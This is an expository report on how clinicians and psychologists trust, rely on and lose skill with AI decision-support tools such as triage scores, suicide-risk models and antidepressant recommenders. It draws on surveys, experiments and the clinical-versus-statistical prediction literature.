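# Trust, loss of skill and assurance in AI decision-support tools for clinicians and psychologists

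## What the tools do, and what trust, deskilling and assurance mean

A clinical decision-support tool is software that informs a person's decision about a particular patient but does not make it. Some tools apply a fixed rule that a clinician could work through on paper. Others run machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs, or large language models, which write text. Doctors, psychiatrists and psychologists use them to read scans, rank referrals, choose drugs and prepare assessments. The tools raise three problems. Practitioners say they distrust the tools, yet wrong advice from the tools can still sway them. Practitioners who rarely work unaided may lose skill, and trainees may never develop it. And it is hard to show that a tool and its user are safe together, which takes more than showing that the tool is accurate.

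Suppose a school refers a fourteen-year-old boy to a children's mental health agency in Ontario, Canada, and a psychologist there has to decide how soon someone should see him. She talks to the boy and his family, reads the available records, and completes a standard screening form, which asks her to rate the urgency from "same day" to "not required". The software can then display a score from 0 to 6. Stewart, Withers and Poss (2026), in *Service Urgency for Children and Youth*, built that score from the screening records of 17,564 children, using a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions. The questions for a teenager include ones about danger to himself, violence, flashbacks and an intention to quit school. The clinical team makes the final decision, and if the score and the psychologist's rating differ, the developers advise following the more urgent one.

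In England, a tool is often used earlier in the process. People with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the public psychological therapy service, by typing to a chatbot called Limbic Access. About 40% of the services use it, according to NICE, the body that assesses health technologies for the NHS. The chatbot produces a report for the clinician who will carry out the assessment. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly by employees of the company behind the tool, says the report contains a risk level, questionnaire scores, and the model's inference about the patient's primary and secondary problems. The English clinician therefore reads the model's inference before meeting the patient, whereas the Ontario psychologist records her own opinion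 before she sees the score. Limbic Access falls within the scope of this report because a clinician receives its output and decides, which excludes chatbots that treat patients directly, with no clinician in that role.

### Four kinds of output

Flags on images are the easiest output to check. A guide for health service leaders, NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026), describes camera systems on psychiatric wards that alert staff when a patient leaves bed or spends a long time in a risky area. A nurse can check such an alert by going to look. A clinician can likewise check a flag on a medical scan by examining the same part of the image, though looking does not always settle the question. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a 2026 review of software that finds inflammation around the roots of teeth, cites a comparison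 in which two specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed about 22% of the teeth. Readers agree much more closely on three-dimensional scans, so a dentist who doubts a flag on an X-ray can order one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, readers of X-rays in that comparison scored 0.56, and readers of three-dimensional scans in another study scored 0.88.

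A risk score gives the user less to look at. Since 2017, the US Veterans Health Administration has used a model called REACH VET to scan the health records of veterans in its care every month and list the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk of suicide. Government Executive (2025) reported that the deployed model used 61 variables, including recent suicide attempts, certain prescriptions and emergency visits. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* presents an updated version with 650. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the programme expects clinicians to evaluate each veteran on the list and discuss options with them. The clinician can check the inputs, for instance by confirming that a recorded suicide attempt did happen. The score is much harder to test, because nobody can recalculate it from 650 variables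 in their head, and a patient coming to no harm does not disprove a predicted risk of one in a hundred.

Fixed rules are easier to check. NHS Providers give the example of a rule that sends everyone who scores more than 15 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, to a specialist service. A clinician can easily see whether the rule was applied correctly and what it leaves out, such as whether the patient is already in treatment for a long-standing condition.

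Other tools recommend an option. PETRUSHKA, developed by the University of Oxford (2026), helps a clinician and a patient choose an antidepressant by combining clinical and demographic information with the patient's preferences, particularly about side effects. A prescriber can judge whether the suggestion is sensible, for example by checking whether the drug interacts badly with the patient's other medicines and whether it avoids the side effect the patient most fears. But the prescriber cannot check in the consulting room whether it is the best choice, because the patient will take one drug and nobody will see how the same patient would have done on another.

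Free text from a language model is in some ways the hardest kind of output to inspect, though it looks the easiest. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* (2026) describes Psypilot, an assistant for psychologists. The system turns details of the current case into numerical vectors, uses them to find related passages in a database of clinical guidelines and similar material, and supplies those passages to the model as it writes. The psychologist gets a draft with references, which are slow but straightforward to check. The model's reasoning is harder to check. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes systems whose workings a clinician can inspect directly, such as an established clinical score, from opaque systems that generate a separate account of their output. That account may not match the computation that produced the output, so it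 also needs to be verified, and its fluency is not evidence that it is correct.

Omissions are worse because a reader can discover what a summary left out only by going back to the patient or the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Clinical and patient experts told NICE's committee that some referral tools might present information selectively and so raise the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

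### Why mental health decisions are hard to score

Psychologists mostly have no equivalent of the further checks a dentist can make when an X-ray is doubtful. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron points out that a cardiologist adjusts a drug by a blood pressure reading and an oncologist measures a tumour, while in psychiatry the sensor is the clinician's own brain, which picks up and interprets tone of voice and shifts in body language.

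Clinicians can disagree badly about a diagnosis. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, a 2026 paper, describes the US–UK diagnostic project of fifty years ago, in which American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia at far higher rates than their British colleagues, who tended to diagnose mood disorders. The editors of the diagnostic manuals responded with explicit, rule-based criteria to raise inter-rater reliability, the degree to which clinicians agree about a patient. But two clinicians who apply the same checklist can still agree on a wrong diagnosis.

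A tool inherits this difficulty from its training data. The "right answer" behind the Ontario score is the urgency that an assessor wrote on the form, which Stewart and colleagues did not compare with what later happened to the children. Even a score that matched the assessors perfectly would reproduce their blind spots. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical AI, warns that a model may look accurate because it repeats historical clinical bias. Experts advising NICE suggested comparing the diagnostic codes from ordinary assessments with those from a recognised "gold standard" assessment. That would be an improvement, though the gold standard would most likely be another interview, done more carefully.

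Patient outcomes only partly show whether a tool's recommendations were right. The PETRUSHKA trial enrolled more than 500 adults with major depression in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Patients whose clinicians used the tool were more likely to stay on their antidepressant, and the trial recorded better depression and anxiety scores at 24 weeks. But assessors who did not know which patients' clinicians had used the tool found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks, Psychiatric News reports, and a large amount of data was missing. Judging the tool's recommendations therefore requires choosing a measure first. Henry Greely, a law professor writing in the same American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection as Barron, adds that safety may move in one direction while effectiveness or cost moves in another. Outcomes are also hard to interpret for suicide scores, because clinicians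 act on them. If a veteran on the list receives extra care and survives, the record cannot show whether the alarm was false or the care worked.

### Trust, reliance and the other terms

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on workload, self-confidence and available time, so an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. People may also accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it, according to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). A clinician can therefore honestly report distrust of a tool on a questionnaire and still follow its advice.

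For this reason, trust scores are poor evidence of good use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people take correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Agreement with the tool is also a poor measure of reliance, because a person might have given the same answer without it. In most of the experiments, participants therefore answer, see the advice, and answer again. Researchers can then count how often people with an incorrect first answer switch to correct advice, and how often people with a correct first answer keep it despite incorrect advice. Both counts require a known correct answer. The Ontario case has none, so an observer could see that the psychologist changed her rating but could not tell whether she should have.

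Applied to her and the urgency score, the main terms come out as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A user's willingness to depend on a tool | She tells a survey that she is comfortable using the score |
| Trustworthiness | Whether the tool deserves that trust, given how well it performs and how its owners run it | The score works as well at her agency as it did in the study |
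| Reliance | What the user does with the advice | She sees a 5 and changes "8 to 14 days" to "1 to 3 days" |
| Appropriate reliance | Taking advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | She accepts a high score that caught something she missed, and overrides a low one that missed a suicide plan |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow automated advice, or its silence, against other available evidence | The score is 1, so she discounts the suicide plan |
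| Algorithm aversion | The tendency to reject algorithmic advice even where it outperforms the human | After one bad score she ignores all the good ones |
| Deskilling | The decline of a skill the practitioner once had | When the software is down, she ranks referrals worse than she did before it arrived |
| Never-skilling | A trainee's failure to form a skill because the tool did the task first | Her trainee has always had the score and cannot rank referrals without it |
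| Mis-skilling | Learning a tool's errors as if they were sound practice | The trainee treats one kind of case as routine because the score always ranks it too low |
| Assurance | The work of giving others good reason to believe that a system is safe in its setting | The agency gathers evidence that psychologist and score together miss fewer urgent children than she does alone |

Assurance usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal in a stated setting.

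Automation bias takes two forms, which Greengrass calls commission and omission. In commission, the clinician abandons a correct judgement for the tool's wrong advice. In omission, the clinician misses a problem because the tool gave no alert. In the Ontario data, Stewart and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as a sign that a child needs faster attention. Their published counts imply that assessors wanted to see about 27% of the children scoring 3 or more within a week. That share is the threshold's positive predictive value, the proportion of a tool's alerts that turn out to be correct. The same counts imply that about 42% of the children whom assessors considered that urgent scored below 3, so a clinician who took a low score as reassurance could miss many urgent cases.

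### How the three problems connect

Distrust leads to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. A psychologist who never looks at the score gains nothing from it when it is right, although she keeps practising her own skills. Raising her trust can correct this, but it can also make her trust the tool too much. Lee and See compare paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when their navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They recommend calibration, which means trust that matches what the system can do.

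Uncritical use can also affect clinicians' skills. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, finds several mechanisms of skill loss in the literature: clinicians practise less, wrong prompts distort their judgement, and their role shrinks to approving a machine's output. The British Society of Echocardiography, which represents specialists in heart ultrasound, warns in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* that operators who need not stay engaged can become over-reliant, making errors more likely than when clinicians intervene consistently. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a 2026 perspective, describes both decline and an alternative in which the software takes over routine data extraction and frees the physician for harder judgements. Which outcome prevails is an empirical question, and research on it is most advanced in colonoscopy.

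Loss of skill matters for assurance because many safety arguments rely on the clinician. NICE's committee concluded that referral tools such as Limbic Access are low risk to use while more evidence is gathered, partly because they make no clinical judgement independently of the professional. It also said the tools' effect on clinical decision making was unclear. Its conclusion therefore depends partly on clinicians checking the tools' output, and nobody has yet measured how well they do this.

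Ontario's rule of following the more urgent opinion prevents a mistaken low score from delaying a child whom the psychologist considers urgent. But this too depends on her forming her view independently. If she has learned to anticipate the score, both opinions will be wrong in the same cases. The next version of the tool could also be worse. Stewart and colleagues used ratings that assessors made in 2015 and 2016, before there was a score to influence them. Developers who retrain the tool on today's ratings would be training it partly on its own past output.

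## Why trust stays low while use rises

The share of licensed US psychologists who use AI tools in their work rose from 29% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, according to the American Psychological Association's yearly survey. In 2025, 92% of respondents had concerns about AI in their field. Two-thirds worried about data breaches, and 60% about inaccurate or invented output. The association drew 30,000 names at random from state licensing records, and 1,742 people completed the questionnaire (Petrova, 2025, *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care*). The rise is probably real, but the survey may overstate it, since the response rate was 6.6% and the sample had the largest share of early-career psychologists in the survey's history. Only about three in ten psychologists used AI at least once a month, so nearly half of the users used it less often.

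People can have concerns about a tool and still trust it. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists asked about trust directly in an October 2025 survey of 528 people, mostly licensed psychologists (*Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice*, 2025). About 63% disagreed to some degree with the statement "I trust AI", and 20% agreed, including 1% who agreed strongly. Yet 57% had used AI for work in the previous six months. Even if everyone who agreed or was neutral had used it, about a fifth of the sample must have used AI at work while saying they did not trust it.

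However, that statement is not about a particular tool or task. A psychologist who disagrees with it may be thinking of a chatbot that invented a reference, and may think differently of a risk score she has used for years.

Surveys of other groups define use in different ways, so their figures do not form a trend. Vernmark and Andersson (2026) worked with the Swedish Psychological Association and published their results in November 2026. *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) covers therapists from 30 countries, recruited through professional networks, though more than half practised in Germany. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption* (Pye, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) covers NHS psychology staff and trainees. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in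 Psychiatry* (2026) covers its members in the US and Canada.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pye and colleagues | 201 NHS psychology staff and trainees, March to July 2025 | Generative AI in a clinical role, however rarely | 58% |
| National Register of Health Service Psychologists | 528 people, mostly licensed psychologists, October 2025 | Any AI use related to work in six months | 57% |
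| American Psychiatric Association | More than 2,000 psychiatrists, January to February 2026 | Any AI use in practice | 60%, since 40% had not used it |
| Vernmark and Andersson | 1,077 Swedish psychologists and students, January to February 2026 | Generative AI at work, daily or weekly | 31% |
| Blease and colleagues | 766 therapists, January to March 2026 | Generative AI in psychotherapy practice, even once | 55% |

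### Paperwork and clinical decisions

American psychologists mostly use AI for paperwork. In Michigan Public's *Psychologists are increasingly using — and worrying about — AI tools, poll finds*, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association lists emails, homework assignments, some report writing and session documentation. Only 8% of the AI users in the association's 2025 survey used it to help with a diagnosis, or less than 5% of all respondents. So most of the rise in the share of psychologists using AI, from 29% to 56%, comes from uses other than decision support.

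Psychiatrists report a similar pattern, with 20% using AI for clinical notes and 12% for administrative tasks. *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), an April press release from the American Psychiatric Association, gives 26% and 16%, but the association corrected these figures in June. The release also says that most psychiatrists do not use AI, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% who had never used it in practice, unless many of the others had tried it and stopped. Members were divided on AI-assisted treatment, with 40% thinking it riskier than traditional methods and 38% thinking it would make professionals more effective.

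The therapists surveyed by Blease and colleagues set different limits on their use of AI. Among those who had used generative AI, 42% had used it to help plan treatment, about as many as had used it for administration. Half of the 115 NHS staff who described their use to Pye and colleagues mentioned direct clinical work, such as planning sessions or drafting a formulation, the psychologist's account of how a person's problems arose and what keeps them going. Part of the difference may come from recruitment, since people interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. "Treatment planning" is also a vague term that could mean asking ChatGPT for a list of sleep exercises or asking it which therapy to offer a suicidal patient. Blease and colleagues did not ask which the therapists meant, or whether anyone checked the AI's answers.

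About 49% of the National Register's respondents thought it ethical to plan treatment with AI, but only 38% thought it ethical to write session notes with it, and only 29% approved of using it to interpret data. These results also suggest that practitioners' acceptance of AI doesn't depend simply on whether a task is paperwork or clinical work. Confidentiality may explain the lower approval for notes, because notes contain what the patient said, while a practitioner can ask for treatment ideas without identifying anybody.

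Use can also rise without individual practitioners deciding to trust a tool. A clinician in an English talking therapies service receives the chatbot's referral report because the service bought the chatbot, and a Veterans Health Administration clinician did not choose the model that produces the monthly suicide-risk list.

### Whether distrust fades with experience

Each of these surveys measured trust or concern only once, so they cannot show that trust has stayed low. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on change over time. It groups 67 papers about hospital systems by how long after the system's introduction the data were collected, from the first weeks to 18 years. Most of the systems applied rules or guidelines, and the most common kind was an alert that interrupts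 a prescriber. Only 13 of the studies covered purely machine-learning systems.

Clinicians' complaints changed over time. In the first six months, they complained that they could not see how a system worked, that it lacked instructions and that it slowed them down. Between seven and twelve months, more of them knew how to use the system, and they began to doubt the accuracy of its input data. Studies covering this period also report delays in care and new kinds of error. After two to five years, clinicians often described combining the system's recommendations with their own judgement and rejecting those that did not fit. Clinicians reported that systems fitted poorly into their working day in both the early and later periods.

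Newton and colleagues think this supports the theory that experience makes people better judges of a system's limits. The theory may be right, but clinicians' accounts of rejecting advice do not show that they rejected the right advice. The review also compares different hospitals using different systems, and people who gave up on a tool in its first month are unlikely to be among the users studied three years later. Nearly half of the papers date from the first six months, and the reviewers excluded another 196 that gave no date for data collection.

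Studies that follow the same users over time are rare and small. In a 2025 pilot, *Feasibility of a computerized clinical decision support system*, a robot delivered decision support during hospital rounds. Six people who used it repeatedly gave its usefulness an average rating of 4.11 at the start and 4.00 at the end, and their ratings for ease of use also changed little. With only six people, the study could easily have missed a real change.

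Some tools meet little resistance. In *Qualitative study on physicians' acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, published in December 2025, all 17 physicians interviewed said that an algorithm for managing anaemia in dialysis patients helped their work and that they wanted to keep using it. The task is narrow, and routine blood tests soon show whether the patient's haemoglobin has changed as intended, whereas a psychologist who accepts a suggested diagnosis has no comparable test to check it.

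### Why practitioners hold back

Some distrust is a sensible response to weak evidence. Of the National Register's 223 respondents who had not used AI, 69% gave concerns about its accuracy or reliability as a reason. Many of the NHS staff who told Pye and colleagues that they did not trust generative AI had seen it produce false or invented material.

Privacy and general ethical concerns were slightly more common reasons among the Register's non-users, at 70% and 71%. A more accurate model would not address a psychologist's worry about where her patient's words will end up. For that, she needs a secure system and a contract with its supplier. The worry is reasonable, since 13% of the AI users in the same survey admitted entering protected health information into AI tools, and a tenth of that group said the tool did not comply with US health privacy law.

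Practitioners also leave tools unused because they don't see them as useful. Pye and colleagues asked NHS staff whether they would use generative AI if they had access and permission, and modelled which attitudes were associated with that intention. Perceived usefulness was the most strongly associated, with a rise of one standard deviation in usefulness corresponding to a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in intention when ease of use and social influence were held constant. Some of this association may be an artefact, because "This would be useful in my job" and "I intend to use this" express nearly the same opinion. A standard check for overlap between the two scales gave 0.88, above the stricter of the usual limits, 0.85. People may also come to find a tool useful because they already use it.

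A useful tool can stop fitting clinical work when other software changes. Newton and colleagues describe hospitals where such changes disrupted the use of a decision-support system, in one case after a year and in another after more than five. Staff who abandon a tool for this reason may still trust its advice completely.

Fear of blame matters too. Just over half of the Register's non-users cited uncertainty about the law.

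Professional identity is harder to measure. Banfi and Crescentini (2026) interviewed 14 Italian psychologists between May and July 2025 for *Algorithmic reconfiguration of mental health care*. The interviewees were mostly happy for software to score standardised tests, summarise notes and manage appointments, but resisted its use for diagnosis and case formulation. One explained that a diagnosis labels a person and sets the course of therapy, so a mistake there matters a great deal. Another said that AI could be "extremely helpful in diagnostics". Banfi and Crescentini take this to mean test administration and scoring, which would fit the pattern, but the phrase could cover more than that. Several interviewees also disliked online therapy platforms, and one complained of degrading treatment and poor pay. Better algorithms will not remove this kind of distrust, because it is directed at companies.

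Pye and colleagues tried to measure how far a perceived threat to professional identity affects willingness to use AI. Staff who felt that AI threatened their professional capabilities were less willing to use it, but adding this factor to a model of willingness raised the share of variation explained only from 78.3% to 78.7%. Staff gave the concern more weight when they answered in their own words. Of the 146 who explained why they did not use generative AI, 36 raised concerns of this kind, as many as mentioned lack of trust. Some said that using it would feel like cheating, and others expected to lose skills. The expectation of losing skills may be correct, in which case it is a practical objection, and calling it a threat to identity makes it sound like a matter of pride.

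Clinicians who feel that using AI would be cheating have reason to expect that colleagues will agree. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, gave each of 276 clinicians one of three descriptions of a physician and asked them to rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for the physician who used no AI, 4.99 for the one who used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 for the one who used it as the main basis for decisions. Even careful use therefore lowered the rating, at least for a physician described on paper. Clinicians who expect to be judged this way may say little about their use of AI, which would make surveys understate it. Employers do little to settle what is acceptable. Only 18% of the therapists surveyed by Blease and colleagues said that an employer or professional body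 had encouraged them to use these tools, and 8% reported a prohibition.

Patients disagree sharply about AI. *Artificial intelligence, mental health services and public (mis)trust?* (Jones, 2025) describes a British Academy project with the Welsh charity Adferiad Recovery that explored the views of therapists and people who use mental health services. Some in both groups could see no safe role for AI, and one therapist thought mental health care was the last place it should be used. Patients feared hacking, misdiagnosis and discrimination. But participants also recognised that some people would rather talk to a machine, and that support available at any hour might keep someone alive until morning. Some thought AI might diagnose more objectively than a person.

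*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of the severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health. In the American Psychological Association's April 2026 survey of 1,242 psychologists, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 97% said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026), written for the Press Association, describes a British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners in which 88% had concerns about the lack of clinical oversight. These opinions are about consumer chatbots, which work without a clinician. They may still affect how psychologists answer when a survey asks whether they trust "AI", because a patient whose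 chatbot agreed with his delusions is more memorable than a risk score that worked.

### The older dispute over statistical prediction

Psychologists were arguing about whether to follow a formula long before these products existed. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person, a clinician's judgment and a formula or table that always treats the same facts the same way. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two on questions such as who would reoffend or succeed in training. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

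The formula can be simple. In the 1960s, Lewis Goldberg used one to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. He added three of the scale scores, subtracted two others, and classified the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. The formula matched the patients' actual diagnoses 70% of the time. The 29 judges who read the same profiles averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

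Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, supported the same conclusion but found that the advantage was modest. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) examined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%, and the rest were roughly level. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material, even though their profession relies on interviews. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners and found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in the most rigorous studies.

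Many psychologists objected that statistics describe groups, while a clinician treats one person. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, answered with the example of Russian roulette. Someone forced to play once would choose a revolver with one bullet over one with five, even though the event is unique and the odds come from a group. That seems right, because probabilities are often all that anyone has to go on in a single case.

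Another objection is that a clinician may know something the formula leaves out. In Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should overrule the formula. But clinicians tend to make too many such exceptions, and they are wrong often enough to lose the formula's advantage. The psychologist Robert Holt complained in the 1950s that the comparisons were unfair because they matched carefully developed formulas against clinicians who had unsuitable data and no chance to refine their methods. This was a fair criticism of some early studies, but formulas kept their advantage in later, better ones.

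A stronger objection is that predicting whether someone will reoffend is only part of a psychologist's work, and these studies cover only questions with an outcome that researchers can score. They provide little evidence on whether a case formulation helps a patient understand her own life. They also compare the formula with the clinician, and a clinician advised by a formula may not do as well as the formula alone.

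Weak evidence cannot be the whole explanation for the distrust in today's surveys, because many psychologists resisted formulas that had repeatedly done well in tests. But researchers had checked those formulas against known outcomes, so the formulas' results do not support relying on a treatment plan from a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested in this way.

### Trust or trustworthiness as the aim

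In a 2013 lecture, *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to trust only what is trustworthy. She rejected the aim of simply increasing trust, because people who trust more will also trust things that do not deserve it. Health services often pursue that aim when they treat low trust as the problem to solve. Following O'Neill's argument, a hospital would first find out how well a tool performs and how its supplier handles data and errors, then give staff the results. Some staff will conclude that the tool is not good enough, and if they are right, that should count as a success.

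Bach and Männikkö (2025), in *The importance of justified patient trust in unlocking AI's potential*, make a similar case about patients who use AI systems directly. They worry more about people who wrongly trust a system than about people who hesitate, since hesitation about new things is normal and easier to anticipate. Their goal is justified trust, which rests on evidence, knowledge or experience. They concede that this is demanding, because users have to think critically every time, and patients may turn to the system when they are least able to do so. Thinking critically is also harder for a clinician at the end of a long shift, though less so than for these patients.

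Even a good tool helps no one if it goes unused. Jones warns that mistrust could deprive patients of improvements such as better preliminary assessments and shorter waits. Meehl's successors could point to decades of decisions that a simple formula would have improved. But a tool's trustworthiness is not obvious, and a busy psychologist will not read a validation study for every product her employer buys.

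This reply is strong where good evidence about a tool already exists, and in those cases a service has every reason to persuade its staff. It is much weaker for most of what psychologists now use, such as general-purpose chatbots that help plan treatment, because nobody yet knows how much benefit psychologists lose by distrusting them. A service cannot find out which situation it is in by asking people whether they "trust AI". It would learn more by taking one named tool, checking its recent recommendations against the best available evidence, and asking the staff who rejected them why.

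## How advice changes a practitioner's judgement

A clinician who uses a decision-support tool forms a first impression of the patient, compares it with the tool's advice, and then revises her judgement or keeps it. The comparison is the hardest step because, when she and the tool disagree, she usually cannot find out on the spot which is right. She relies instead on how sure she feels, how plausible the advice sounds and what she knows of the tool's track record. With a tool such as Limbic Access, the report arrives before the therapist meets the patient, so the therapist has no first impression to compare it with.

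Many experiments copy these steps. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and answered questions about triage, risk and treatment. They then read advice from the language model GPT-4 and reconsidered their answers. The change in their answers is roughly the effect of the advice, though a second look at a case changes some answers even without advice.

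### Measuring reliance

If the judgement is a number, researchers can calculate how far the clinician moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a psychologist thinks a client has a 30% chance of dropping out of therapy, the tool estimates 70%, and she settles on 40%. She moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its figure.

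The best weight to give the tool's advice depends on how accurate the clinician and the tool each are. If their errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.5 gives the smallest error on average when they are equally accurate, and a weight of 0.8 does so when the tool's typical error is half the size of the clinician's. The measure is undefined when the tool gives the same figure as the clinician, because the formula then divides by zero. It therefore misses the effect of agreement, which can make a clinician surer of a wrong estimate.

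Many clinical decisions are choices between options. For these decisions, researchers can use the two measures that Raees and Papangelis looked for in their review. The correction rate is the share of wrong first judgements that practitioners correct after receiving correct advice. The resistance rate is the share of correct first judgements that practitioners keep after receiving wrong advice.

In a hypothetical example, a clinician sees 100 patients, and the clinician's first judgement is right for 80 of them. The tool gives right advice on 15 of the other 20 and wrong advice on 10 of the 80.

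| How she uses the tool | Wrong judgements corrected (out of 15) | Right judgements lost (out of 10) | Right in the end (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows it selectively | 9 | 3 | 86 |
| Follows it with less discrimination | 9 | 8 | 81 |
| Always follows it | 15 | 10 | 85 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 15 | 0 | 95 |

Her correction rate is 60% in both the second and third rows, but her resistance rate is 70% in the second and 20% in the third. In the second row, she does slightly better than the tool would do alone. In the third, she gets only one more patient right than she would unaided, and would have done better to follow the tool every time. In 25 cases, either she or the tool was right and the other was wrong. She accepts the tool's advice in 12 of these cases in the second row and 17 in the third, so a manager who tracked only how often she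 followed the tool might conclude that she did better in the third.

### Psychiatrists, family doctors and psychologists

In an experiment by Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021), wrong advice made clinicians' choice of antidepressant worse, and right advice did not clearly improve it. The researchers recruited 220 US clinicians, 89% of them in psychiatry, and gave each 17 scenarios built from five fictional patients with depression. Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 came with a recommendation presented as coming from a machine-learning model, but the researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had already rated 24 treatments for each patient, scoring a best choice 1, a fair one 0.5 and a poor one 0.

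Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. Across all the scenarios with advice they averaged 0.356, so the tool made no difference overall. A clinician who always took its top recommendation would have scored 0.667. When the advice was wrong, the wrong drug was at the top of a list of five, but the other four were reasonable choices. Clinicians' confidence hardly changed, at 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 with wrong advice.

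Some participants may have clicked through without reading the advice, which casts some doubt on these averages. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, against 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Greater familiarity also went with higher ratings of the advice's usefulness and with lower accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues treat this as a finding about familiarity, but 5% is close to what someone would get by picking one of the 24 drugs at random. A fifth of the sample claimed extreme familiarity, which seems a lot for psychiatrists in 2019, and the researchers recruited through social media and paid each participant with a $20 gift card. If some participants did not read the advice, those who did responded to it more strongly than the averages suggest, both when it helped and when it misled them.

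In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 420 US primary care physicians to read about a hypothetical patient with symptoms of depression or ADHD. The physicians first said whether they would treat the patient, by prescribing an antidepressant or making an ADHD referral. An AI tool then recommended treatment or advised against it, at random. When the tool disagreed with them, 66.7% of physicians who had been against treatment changed their minds, compared with only 21.6% of those who had been in favour.

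Even when the tool's advice matched their view, 18.2% of physicians against treatment and 4.6% of those in favour changed their answer. Subtracting these rates leaves an effect of about 48 percentage points towards treatment and 17 points away from it. The experiment had no right answer, so it cannot show whether the changes would have helped the patient. Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may feel more exposed to blame if they decline a treatment that a tool has recommended. A referral or a common antidepressant may also have seemed fairly safe to physicians who were already unsure.

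The physicians also underestimated the tool's influence when it recommended treatment. Of those who had been against treatment and then saw a recommendation to treat, 66.7% changed their decision, but only 26.7% said that they would have decided differently without the tool. There was no such gap in the other direction, where 21.6% changed their decision and 26.5% reported an influence. Perhaps physicians who switched to treatment found clinical reasons for it afterwards and forgot that the tool's recommendation had come first. A service that asks its staff whether a tool affects their decisions could therefore get sincere answers that are badly wrong.

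Psychologists seem to prefer advice that matches what they already think. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) showed mental health professionals and trained psychology students patient descriptions and assessment and triage advice from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the advice more, and accepted it more readily, when it agreed with their initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that contradicted their diagnosis.

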